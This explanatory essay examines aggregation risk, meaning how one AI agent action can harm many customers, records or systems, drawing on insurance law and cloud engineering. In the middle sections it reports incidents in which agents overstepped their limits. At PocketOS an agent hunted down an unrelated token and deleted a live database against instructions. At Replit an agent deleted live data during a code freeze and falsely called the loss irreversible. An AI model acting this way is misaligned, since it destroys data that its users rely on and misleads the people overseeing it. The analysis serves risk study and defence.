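# Aggregation Risk When One AI Agent Action Affects Many Customers, Records or Systems

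## What it means for one agent action to affect many at once

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other software, whereas a chatbot only writes text. Once a firm gives an agent access to its billing system or customer database, a single mistaken command can alter every customer's data. Aggregation risk, a term from insurance, is the risk that one action or cause produces many losses together. Cloud engineers have worked on much the same problem for years and call it "blast radius".

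### One fee, two million accounts

Take a firm with two million customer accounts and an agent that answers support requests. A customer writes that the firm charges her $30 a month, though she agreed to $12. The agent looks up her account, finds that she is right, and sends the database this command:

`UPDATE accounts SET monthly_fee = 12`

The command should have ended with a condition that selected only her account, such as `WHERE account_id = 48213`. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a WHERE condition selects the rows to change, and a command without one changes every row in the table. The command was valid, and no error message appeared. All two million accounts now carry a fee of $12. Customers who used to pay $8 will pay more, while those who used to pay $200 will pay less and probably won't report it. The command overwrote the old fees, so the firm needs a backup or a log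 to work out who owes what.

Each row in that table is a database record containing one customer's account number, name and fee. A tool call is one request from the agent to another program, and the agent made two, the lookup and the update. Only the update was an action, meaning a tool call that has taken effect and changed or disclosed something outside the agent. Emailing the whole account list to the customer would also have been an action, even though it would have left every record unchanged. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, similarly sorts tools by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. One of its examples of an action tool grades students in bulk. A tool like that affects many people in ordinary use, even when no condition has been forgotten.

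*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, which comes from what a system writes or recommends, from action risk, which comes from what it executes. The distinction matters to insurers because the same model may pose a modest risk as a drafting tool under constant supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. In the fee example, if the agent had shown its proposed command to a clerk, the clerk would have had a chance to notice the missing condition.

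The database accepted the command because the agent presented a credential, a key or token that proves to a system what its holder may do there. The set of things a credential permits is its scope, and this one permitted fee changes on any account. Nobody at the firm decided that the agent should be able to change two million fees at once, but because it could change any fee, it could change all of them. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security. Systems typically check an identity's privileges once, at login, and leave them fixed afterwards, on the assumption that the software holding them will follow a set logic. An agent's next step, however, depends on whatever text it has just read. In their example, an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

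Suppose the firm rents its database from a software platform that many other firms also use. Each of these firms is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data sit on a platform shared with others. If the platform works as it should, the firm's credential gives access only to its own data, and the damage stops at two million accounts. But an agent working for the platform's operator, with the operator's credential, could make the same omission and rewrite the fees of every tenant.

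### Three counts that do not add up

An action's reach is the number of customers, records and systems it affects, counted separately. The fee command reached two million customers (if each holds one account), two million records and one system. If an invoicing program reads the new fees that night and a mail program sends the bills, the number of systems rises to three and the other two counts stay the same.

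Adding the counts of customers, records and systems into one figure is misleading. An agent at the software firm PocketOS deleted a storage volume, which is the cloud's equivalent of a disk. The command to delete a volume names a single object, so it looks like a small event in a log, but on a shared platform a volume can hold millions of records for many client firms. The table uses invented figures to compare the fee command with two deletions, and includes only the customers, records and systems that each command affects directly.

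| Action | Customers | Records | Systems | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee command without its condition | 2,000,000 people | 2,000,000 | 1 | 4,000,001 |
| Deleting a storage volume that client firms share | 300 firms | 5,000,000 | 1 | 5,000,301 |
| Deleting one firm's old activity logs | 1 firm | 6,000,000 | 1 | 6,000,002 |

Deleting old logs has the highest sum of the three, though it is very likely the least harmful. The 300 firms that may be unable to trade tomorrow add almost nothing to the sum in their row. In the fee example, the sum also counts the same people twice, once as customers and once as records. The number of customers also depends on who is included. Each of the 300 firms has customers of its own, so the same deletion could accurately be described as affecting 300 customers or several million.

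A weighted score is more sensible than a plain sum but runs into a related difficulty. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) computes one for agents that repair faulty online services. For a proposed repair *a*, the score is

B(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

where the sum runs over the services downstream of the repair, *w*(*s*) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) estimates the chance that the repair degrades it. The estimate comes from a simulation. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate stands more than five percentage points higher, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated period in which that holds. For choosing among repairs this seems reasonable, because the worry there is an outage. The fee command would score close to zero. Every service would go on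 answering at its normal speed, without errors, and give out the wrong fee.

### What aggregation risk is not

Aggregation refers to losses that share a common origin. If two million separate errors had produced two million wrong fees, the total damage might be the same, but there would be no aggregation. Several other kinds of agent failure superficially resemble aggregation.

A very large loss to one person is a different problem from aggregation risk. An agent that sends a customer's $400,000 house deposit to the wrong account causes terrible harm, but only to that customer. The fee command might make each bill wrong by $5 on average, which is too little to ruin anyone, but the errors would total $10 million a month.

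Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) test these two dimensions separately in *AURA-Eval*. They take recorded agent runs, cut each one off at a risky decision, and rewrite the situation to change, as nearly as possible, only one property. "Harm intensity" is how harmful the action's direct output is. "Scale" is how many distinct entities the action directly touches, for instance one recipient or all employees. Other properties include how far other systems depend on the target and whether anyone can undo the action. The model under test then writes its next thought and action, and a panel of language models judges whether the action is safe. Across 20 models and 1,249 test items, the rates of unsafe action were particularly high when the rewriting changed either the scale or the amount of human oversight. This is some evidence that models do not reliably become more careful when an action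 could affect more people. However, the tests cover only the next step in a written scenario, and the judges are themselves models, though Shang and colleagues checked them against human annotations.

A low error rate does not rule out aggregation either. Suppose one agent gets one fee correction in a thousand wrong, and each error affects one customer. Over two million requests it produces 2,000 wrong fees, spread over months, and the firm can fix them as complaints come in. A second agent makes one mistake in two million requests, but that mistake is to issue the command without its condition, which produces two million wrong fees. A firm that compared the agents on accuracy alone would pick the second because its error rate is 2,000 times lower, even though it produces 1,000 times as many wrong fees.

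Faults that spread in steps are harder to separate from aggregation, because real incidents often contain both. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 21 April 2011. An incorrectly executed network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one zone (a group of data centres with its own power and core network) unavailable. This was aggregation, because a single change caused many losses. The failure then spread in steps. Volumes that had lost contact with their copies tried to make new ones, and each attempt required negotiation with a central control service. Repeated retries overloaded that service, which began to fail for customers across the whole region.

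The later stages differ in that someone could, in principle, have stepped in between them. *Airlock* (2026) studies how much harm such an intervention can prevent in a smart-home service where a planning agent writes a device schedule once, at start-up. With a faulty schedule, a late alert and no intervention, 13 bad lamp commands per run still took effect after the alert. Shutting down the faulty agent's whole team protected the lamps but also meant losing the assistant. Blocking every device command also stopped an unrelated agent that was working properly. Both options are poor, but they exist because the harm arrived one command at a time. When the database commits the fee change, all two million records change together, so an alert a second later is too late to prevent any of the changes.

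The reverse arrangement is many agents attacking one victim. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August report by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

### Two vocabularies

Insurers were concerned with joint losses long before software could cause them. In May 1861, a fire swept through the Swiss town of Glarus. Swiss Re's *150 years of managing risks* recounts that the threat such a catastrophe posed to the country's insurers prompted the founding of Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a firm that insures insurers), in 1863. Hannover Re, another reinsurer, defines an accumulation loss in its glossary as the sum of individual losses that various policyholders incur from the same event, such as a windstorm or an earthquake.

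The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2021) applies the idea to computer networks. It uses "accumulation risk" and "aggregation risk" interchangeably for claim costs that build up beyond what the insurer anticipated because many exposures depend on the same event or a related one. Its example is a cloud provider whose failure interrupts the business of many companies at once. Captive International's *‘Words matter’ in aggregation risk* (2025) reports that a speaker at a workshop of London underwriters named AI, cyber threats and natural hazards as areas of changing risk.

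Keeping the two insurance terms separate helps when an agent causes the loss. Accumulation is exposure to many policyholders who could all suffer losses from one cause. The fee command harms two million people, but the firm may be the only policyholder involved, in which case its insurer faces a very large loss from one client. If an agent deletes the shared storage volume, 300 client firms may each claim on their own policy, some of them with the same insurer. Zhu points to a still wider form of accumulation, in which many insured firms depend on the same model provider or software connectors.

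"Aggregation" also has a narrower legal meaning. Mondaq's *Counting Claims After Lloyds TSB* explains that an aggregation clause lets the parties to a policy treat two or more claims as one when a unifying factor defined in the policy links them. The clause governs how to count losses after they have happened, while aggregation risk is the chance that they happen together.

Software engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives. In an early use in cloud engineering, *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016), a post by Amazon's chief technology officer on All Things Distributed, describes managing the blast radius of a failure as a fundamental skill the company had developed. Brooker and colleagues give the term a more exact meaning. Amazon's engineers try to make outages rare and short, and they also try to reduce the number of resources and customers that each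 outage affects, an effort they call blast radius reduction.

The idea of a blast radius covers human commands as well as broken hardware. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) mentions a rule against touching more than one zone at a time, which new engineers at the company learn within their first week, if not on their first day. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the term to agents. An agent's blast radius depends on what it is able to do, and a warning in its prompt does not reduce it. Jarmak's example is an incident in which a database and the data needed to recover it were in the same reachable domain.

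The explosion metaphor is flawed because an explosion weakens with distance, and there is no distance in a database table. The two-millionth account was as exposed to the fee command as the first. "Reach" doesn't imply that the effect weakens, and it keeps the count of what an action affected separate from the money anyone lost.

Anyone who gives an agent a credential has to decide how to measure both the most an action could affect (potential reach) and what it did affect (realised reach), and how to cap that reach. The cap should not depend on predicting what the agent will do. Shi and colleagues argue that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever exceed a fixed set of permissions. Their proof imagines an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes everything if and only if the program finishes. Predicting the deletion would require knowing whether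 the program will finish, which no computer can determine for every program. This result concerns worst cases and leaves open how predictable a particular support agent may be. A database rule that blocks any fee change affecting more than one row needs no such prediction, because it only counts rows. Setting the limit is harder for tasks such as bulk grading, where a correct command affects hundreds of records.

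## How a single action comes to reach so many

As the one-line fee command showed, the length of a command doesn't indicate how many people it will affect. That number can grow in five ways. The command may select many records. It may change one object that many people depend on. It may run on a platform that serves many tenants. Other programs may react to the change automatically. Or the agent may apply a mistaken rule repeatedly, faster than anyone checks its work. Real incidents often combine several of these ways, but each increases the number at a different step.

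### Where the number grows

With a bulk command, the database does the multiplying. The agent never lists the rows that it changes and may never learn how many there were. A condition that is present but too broad is harder for a reviewer to catch than a missing one. Suppose the customer with the $30 fee is on the "basic" plan, and the agent writes:

`UPDATE accounts SET monthly_fee = 12 WHERE plan = 'basic'`

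An agent's accidental edit to the basic plan's fee looks like a deliberate price change. If 400,000 customers are on that plan, the fee changes for all of them. Similarly, an email address such as "all-customers" is one recipient in the agent's tool call, but the mail server expands it into the full list.

A command can also name one thing, such as a storage volume, configuration file or permission group, and still affect thousands of people because they all depend on it. Suppose a contractor can't open a folder of payroll files that she needs. The agent adds the group "Contractors" to the folder's list of readers instead of adding only her. The log shows one change to one folder, but all 900 members of the group can now read everyone's salary.

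Accidents with shared objects can happen without an agent. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Up to 615,000 members could not see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*. Google Cloud had copied the data across a region, which protects against the failure of a machine or building but helps little when the operator deletes everything, including the copies. UniSuper had also kept backups elsewhere.

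On a platform with many tenants, one action affects more customers when the platform's own software applies a change, or passes on a failure, to all of them. Normally, an agent would need the operator's credential to cause this. Railway, which rents out servers and databases, has three million users, according to Latent Space's *Railway*, an interview with its chief executive, Jake Cooper. On 19 May 2026, a Google Cloud outage caused a major outage at Railway. Railway had spread its machines across its own data centres, Google's cloud and Amazon's, with spare connections between them, but the function that located customers' programs still depended on Google. Nothing suggests that an agent was involved, but a person or agent able to break that function could have affected a similar number of customers.

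Connected systems can increase the number of people affected after the agent has finished. For example, an airline's agent might mark the wrong flight as cancelled, changing one field in one record. The booking program then refunds 180 passengers, a mail program emails them not to come to the airport, and a third program releases their hotel rooms. Each program is working as its designers intended. Correcting the field afterwards repairs the record but doesn't recall the emails, and by then some passengers will have bought other tickets. The delay before connected systems act varies widely. In the fee example, the invoices go out at night, so the firm has until evening to notice the error, whereas an automatic refund may go out within a second.

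The last route is a small action repeated many times. An agent that has misunderstood the refund policy may make the same mistake on every request it handles. If it handles *r* customers an hour and nobody notices for *t* hours, it reaches *r* × *t* customers. A clerk making the same mistake, at five minutes per request, would reach 96 people in an eight-hour day. For an agent, *r* may be limited only by the software it calls. Railway's *Public API* lists limits of 10,000 requests an hour and 50 a second for customers on its "Pro" plan, so a program could use up its hourly allowance in 200 seconds. At one customer per request, eight hours at the hourly limit would come to 80,000 customers. Railway's interface is for managing servers, not paying refunds, but the figures give an idea of the speeds that ordinary business software permits.

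Retries are a common source of repeated mistakes. Railway warns developers that repeating a request that has already gone through may duplicate its effect. An agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one and retries it will charge the customer twice, and if it misreads every confirmation the same way, it will charge every customer twice. If it makes 80,000 such calls, they all result from the same mistaken rule, but insurers and engineers differ on whether to count them as one action or 80,000, as the next section discusses.

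### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. It rented its storage from Railway. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those businesses were using. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

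The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

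The agent then sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation or checking whether it held live data.

The volume's backups were lost with it. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the most recent backup he could recover from was three months old. Every reservation from the previous three months was missing, so when people came to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

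Restoring the old backup also caused a problem in a connected system. Firms that had signed up within the past three months no longer had accounts in the PocketOS database, but Stripe, the company that processed their payments, still had their records and kept billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. This resembles the automatic follow-on work in the airline example, except that the trouble here came from a program that had received no change and kept running as before.

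The PocketOS deletion affected many customers mainly because they all depended on the single volume named in the agent's request. A limit on the number of requests would not have helped, since the deletion used only one request out of thousands. Crane did not publish the number of firms or records affected, so neither number is known. Neither he nor Railway mentioned any damage to Railway's other customers, which suggests that the separation between Railway's tenants held, although the rental firms had no such separation from one another.

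When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what he calls a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the volume was shared with production, and had broken its instructions against destructive commands. This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something writes a likely explanation from the text in its context, which here included Crane's angry question and the rules the agent had broken. The record of the requests is better evidence, and it is enough to show that the token allowed destructive commands that the instructions forbade. This fits Jarmak's observation that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce an agent's blast radius.

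Railway published its account four days after the deletion, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agreed with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete`, and that Railway's software carried out the request as it would have for any program with a valid token. The two accounts differ over the token and the backups.

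Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered four levels of access, from a whole account down to the permissions a user grants to a particular app, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind of token. He conceded that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane overstated his case, because Railway's documentation describes a project token that works in only one environment. A project token limited to staging could not have touched production.

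But Crane was right about operations. The documentation lists limits on where a token works but none on what it may do there, except for the permissions that users grant to outside apps. If Crane had picked a project token to manage the web domains of his live service, it would have covered the production environment, and as far as the documentation shows, its holder could still have deleted the production volume. The broad token made the potential reach unnecessarily large because it covered every workspace in the account, but it is less clear that a narrower one would have prevented this deletion.

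Railway's *Backups* still contains the warning Crane quoted, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also kept a second set, which it calls disaster backups, at another site. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had spread to the records of the backups and made them "look unavailable" to the customer, so Crane could see no recent backup even though the data still existed. He accurately reported what he could see, but his conclusion that three months of data were gone turned out to be wrong.

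Cooper first replied on X that such a deletion should not be possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that both men said the restoration took about 30 minutes from when they made contact. A post by Crane dated 27 April, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, also reports the recovery. The rental firms therefore spent most of a weekend without records that took about half an hour to restore. The action reached as many firms as it would have if the data had been lost for good, but the loss was much smaller. It would have been smaller still if Crane had known on Friday that the second set of backups existed.

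Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through its programming interface would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Customers who deleted a volume by hand in the dashboard already had those 48 hours, but an agent sending requests directly did not. Code that Abdelwahab had published before the incident shows how such a gap can arise. One function handled both kinds of deletion, and it deleted at once unless the caller asked for a delay and supplied certain details. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

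Abdelwahab wrote that with these changes the issue can't happen again. That seems right for a deleted volume if somebody notices within two days, as somebody at PocketOS did within minutes. The changes don't cover a command that empties the tables inside a database, because that doesn't delete the volume. Guardrails, a product Railway was promoting that week, had two policies at the time, which restricted public web addresses and public network connections but not data deletion. Later sections discuss delayed deletion and narrow credentials as general remedies.

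Crane also blamed Railway for encouraging agents to connect to its platform through a special server for AI tools. The agent at PocketOS bypassed that server with an ordinary web request, as any script could have done. This slightly weakens his complaint, but it also weakens Railway's reassurance that the server offers only a fixed set of tools, since an agent that finds a token elsewhere on the machine doesn't need the server.

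### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent from another company, Replit, had deleted a customer's live database. Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. Users call this way of working vibe coding, and they can state their goals without needing to understand the code (Nolan, 2025). Such a user has little chance of spotting a dangerous command, even if it appears on the screen.

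The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the software. During the freeze, the agent ran the command `npm run db:push`. According to LatestLY's report on Lemkin's screenshots, the agent wrote that it had not asked first and that the command had destroyed data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

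In projects of this kind, that command usually makes the structure of a database match the structure described in the code, which can mean deleting whole tables. Like the fee command, it contains no customer's name and no condition that selects rows. But customers' data was at risk because the preview and live versions of the app shared a database, not because the command lacked a filter. Lemkin's own account, on SaaStr, names the shared database as the biggest problem and says he had assumed the two versions had separate ones. On a separate test database, the command would have destroyed only test data. It could reach so many customers because Replit had connected the agent's workspace to the live data before the agent did anything.

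SaaStr also counts eleven warnings to the agent, in capital letters, not to make changes. In both this case and the PocketOS case, written instructions forbade what the agent did, but its access permitted it.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. SFist (2025) reported that Replit restored the database from a backup and attributed the agent's statement to "hallucination", the usual word for false statements that a language model produces. The counts of executives and companies came from the same agent, so they also deserve some caution. Comparing the systems before and after an incident is a more reliable way to assess the damage than relying on the agent's description.

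Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. According to its documentation, Replit now gives each published app its own production database. Publishing a new version still applies changes in the structure of the development tables to the production tables. A mistaken change by the agent could therefore still reach customers' data, but now only when somebody publishes, and that person has a chance to review the change first.

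### Incidents in which the agent did less

Other incidents that people cite as agent failures fit the pattern less well, and each needs some sorting out.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. In the main one, in December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, saying an engineer had misconfigured the access controls. It said the event affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and denied that a second outage had affected its cloud business.

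Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The access controls limited what the agent could affect, and within those limits the agent chose to delete the environment. Similarly, at PocketOS a person created the token and an agent used it. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage using any tool. Its reply leaves open whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment, which outsiders can't judge without knowing the task. If Amazon's description of the extent is accurate, the environment was a shared object with a fairly modest reach, since the deletion affected only one service in one region.

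In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of organisations, without any mistake by the agent. Drift talks to visitors on its customers' websites. To record those conversations, it held tokens that gave it access to each customer's account at Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and customer data. The attackers copied data out of these accounts between about 8 and 18 August. Google, whose security researchers investigated the thefts, said that more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

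In this case, attackers used the potential reach of an agent on a platform with many tenants. Each firm had granted access only to its own Salesforce account, which was reasonable for each firm individually, but Salesloft held all the tokens. The number of firms affected grew when the attackers obtained the tokens together. They still had to query each firm's account separately, so a limit on what one tool call may affect would have done little. The case also shows that an agent's potential reach matters even if the agent never makes a mistake.

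In an incident at Meta in March 2026, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it, according to a report by The Information. The agent posted its answer without the colleague's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers without permission could see large amounts of company and user data. The agent itself changed only one discussion thread, and the employee then exposed the data using their own access. In Zhu's terms this is information risk rather than action risk, and tighter credentials for the agent would not have reduced it. Reducing it would have required someone to check the advice or restrict what one employee could expose.

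Serviceaide, a software vendor, reported a breach affecting 483,126 patients of Catholic Health, a hospital group in New York State. Its notice attributed the breach to a database that had inadvertently been open to the public from 19 September to 5 November 2024, and did not mention an AI agent. The ABA Banking Journal, a publication of the American Bankers Association, blamed an AI agent for a breach of 483,000 patient records, a widely repeated figure that matches the Serviceaide breach. Serviceaide sells AI agents, which may be how the story changed in retelling. The exposed database shows how one setting on a shared object can affect hundreds of thousands of people, but there is no published evidence that an agent changed the setting.

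### Why these cases give no rate

Journalists reported these incidents because they were large, or because the agent had behaved strangely. Suppose agents make 10,000 mistakes in a year, of which 9,990 affect one record each and ten destroy a whole database. Newspapers might cover eight of the ten and none of the others. A reader would conclude that an agent's mistakes usually affect thousands of people, when in this example only one in a thousand does. Calculating a real rate would also require the number of commands that agents sent without incident, which neither Railway nor Replit has published.

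Damage that people notice at once is also more likely to be reported. When a database disappears, customers call within hours. A fee that is wrong by $5, or a group with access to a folder it shouldn't see, may go unnoticed for months, and the firm that eventually finds the error has little reason to announce it. This may be why none of the published cases above is a clear example of a wrong filter or of a mistaken rule that an agent applied to thousands of customers. Their absence from the reports doesn't show that those routes are rarer.

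Most of the accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his, Railway used its reply to describe its products, and Amazon was defending a coding agent that it sells. But Crane and Railway agree that one request with a valid token deleted a live volume immediately, and Lemkin and Replit agree that an agent doing development work could delete live data. One such case is enough to show that written instructions can fail to keep an agent away from customers' data. Estimating how often they fail would also require records of small and harmless mistakes, which firms log but seldom publish.

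## What counts as one action and as one loss

An agent that applies one mistaken rule to 10,000 customers has taken 10,000 actions if we count tool calls, but an engineer tracing the fault would probably count only one. The method of counting can determine whether a limit stops the agent and whether an insurer pays £2m or nothing.

### One misreading, 10,000 deposits

Suppose a travel firm promises to return a customer's £500 deposit if she cancels with at least 30 days' notice. The firm's AI agent takes this to mean 30 working days, or about six weeks, and keeps the deposits of people who cancelled five weeks ahead. By the time anyone notices, 10,000 customers have each lost £500, a total of £5m.

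An AI agent that handles travel cancellations could wrongly keep 10,000 deposits with one bulk command that marks the customers' accounts as having forfeited them. It could also send 10,000 separate commands over several months, as cancellations arrive. Or 50 travel firms with the same booking terms could each run a copy of the agent, and each copy could wrongly keep 200 deposits, one at a time. Customers lose the same total amount in all three cases.

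| Unit | One bulk command | 10,000 separate commands | Copies at 50 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Decisions | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 50 to 10,000 |
| Tasks | 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 50 to 10,000 |
| Underlying causes | 1 | 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Customers who lose money | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Tool calls are the easiest to count, since software can log each one, but their number is a poor guide to the harm.

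Counting decisions is harder, because one decision and many can produce the same log of commands. A language model usually starts each session with no memory except what the surrounding software passes to it. If the travel firm opens a new session for each cancellation, the agent interprets the booking terms again each time and makes the same mistake 10,000 times. If the agent once saved a note that notice is counted in working days, and later sessions only follow that note, there was arguably only one decision.

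A task is whatever somebody asked the agent to do, so the number of tasks depends on how the firm arranges its work. The 10,000 wrong commands could belong to 10,000 tasks (one per customer), to 100 daily batches with 100 mistakes in each, or to a single standing instruction to handle cancellations. The firm could switch between these arrangements without changing what happens to any customer.

Counting by underlying cause groups the most losses together, but it is hard to know how far back to look. The booking terms were ambiguous, but perhaps the agent read them correctly until the model's provider released an update on 3 March. In that case, the damage required both the ambiguous terms and the update. The firm's failure to test the update also contributed, and if each of the 50 firms failed to test it, there are 50 such failures. Further back, every mistake the agent makes results from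 the firm's decision to use it, but that cause is too broad to distinguish one loss from another.

Losses also need a unit, because the number of deposits lost may differ from the number of customers. A couple who booked together may share one deposit, and a customer who booked two holidays may lose two. In liability insurance, which covers what a firm owes to other people, the usual unit is the claim, meaning one person's demand for compensation. On that basis, the travel firm's 10,000 customers could bring 10,000 claims.

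### What the count is worth

Many liability policies set a deductible and a limit for each claim. The deductible is the part of the claim that the insured firm pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the aggregation clause combines several claims, they share one deductible and one limit.

Suppose a policy has a £1,000 deductible and a £2m limit per claim. If the travel firm's 10,000 losses of £500 are separate claims, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one claim, the firm bears the first £1,000 of the £5m total and the insurer pays up to the £2m limit, so the firm wants the losses to count as one claim.

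Suppose instead that the agent had cost 100 corporate customers £50,000 each, again £5m in total. If the losses count as separate claims, the insurer pays £49,000 on each, or £4.9m altogether, provided the policy has no yearly limit. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays £2m, so the firm would now prefer 100 claims and the insurer would prefer one.

For a fixed total loss of £5m, the insurer pays the same under both ways of counting when 3,000 customers lose about £1,667 each, because 3,000 payments of about £667 also come to £2m. Aggregation helps the firm if more customers share the loss, and generally helps the insurer if fewer do. A consumer business whose agent makes many small errors will therefore tend to want aggregation, but it has to agree to the wording before it knows what kind of errors its agent will make.

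In the UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), Lord Toulson gave this two-sidedness as a reason for judges to read aggregation clauses without favouring a broad or a narrow meaning. The sums at stake can be large. Osborne Clarke's *Court of Appeal examines aggregation issues in insurance contracts* describes a restaurant chain that claimed more than £16m for closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, but would recover only £2.5m if its losses counted as one loss.

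The 50 travel firms each have their own policy, and a clause in one firm's policy would not normally combine its losses with another firm's. Each firm owes its 200 customers a total of £100,000. If its policy treats those losses as one claim, it recovers £99,000, and an insurer that covers all 50 firms pays out £4.95m. That insurer may have reinsurance with its own deductible, say £1m per event. If the reinsurance contract treats the 50 payments as separate events, the reinsurer pays nothing. If it treats them as one event, the reinsurer pays £3.95m.

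### Events, causes and series

Aggregation clauses differ mainly in what has to link the losses. In *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the difference between an "event" and an "originating cause". After heavy losses at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, investors sued the agents responsible. The agents claimed on their insurance, and one of their insurers claimed from its own reinsurer, Axa. The insurance grouped losses by originating cause and the reinsurance by event. The lower courts had held that the losses should be grouped in the same way under both contracts, but the Lords allowed Axa's appeal.

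In the Court of Appeal's *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited* (2022), Lady Justice Andrews quoted Lord Mustill's explanation that an event happens at a particular time, at a particular place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs or even the absence of something. He added that the word "originating" opens up "the widest possible search for a unifying factor" in the history of the losses. She also quoted a later judge's simpler version, in which an event is what happened and a cause is why it happened. In the travel example, keeping a deposit is an event and the misreading is its cause.

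An insurer can therefore pay its customer for one large loss while its reinsurer treats that loss as several smaller ones, each with its own deductible. Some policies define an event even more narrowly. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes a travel company that had refunded more than £10m to customers during the pandemic. Its policy paid up to £100,000 for any one event, defined as a "sudden, unforeseen and identifiable occurrence". An agent's misreading that nobody notices for months is unlikely to count as sudden.

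Even when looking for an originating cause, Lady Justice Andrews warned against going so far back that the cause no longer explains what happened. She gave the example of an architect whose client complained of both unsafe structural engineering and missing details in the designs. The judge in that case thought "poor initial design" was too general to unite the two complaints. "The firm used an agent" would presumably be too general as well.

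A "related series of acts or omissions" is a narrower link, as a group of banks learned in Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance (2003). CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* recounts that the banks had sold people private pensions in place of their employers' schemes, and that customers alleged the sales staff had given bad advice. Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure* puts the number of claims at around 22,000. With about £125m at stake, the average claim was roughly £5,700. Mondaq's *Aggregation of Losses* puts the deductible at £1m per claim and the highest claim at £35,000. Every claim would have fallen below the deductible if treated separately, so here the insured banks argued for aggregation.

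The banks' policy allowed one deductible where claims resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The banks argued that all the bad advice came from one failure by management to train and monitor the sales staff properly. According to Mondaq's *Aggregation of Pension Mis-Selling Claims*, the Court of Appeal accepted in 2001 that a common origin of this kind could be enough for a single deductible. The courts were deciding a preliminary question on assumed facts, so they didn't have to establish whether the management failure had happened.

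The Lords reversed the decision. As Mondaq explains, a bank's liability to a customer arose from the adviser's failure in that customer's case, not from the lack of training behind it. Lord Hoffmann thought the words in brackets could not be much wider than the main words before them. Devereux Chambers' *Aggregation of insurance claims* reports his objection that this would let the tail wag the dog. On his reading, a related series consists of acts that together resulted in each of the claims. If an agent deleted a firm's backups and then its live database, the two commands would fit this description, because customers would have lost their data only through both together.

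Lord Hobhouse would have gone somewhat further and included a seller who used the same misleading document to mis-sell a pension scheme to one person after another. The other three judges took no position on this difference, so the 2003 decision left it open.

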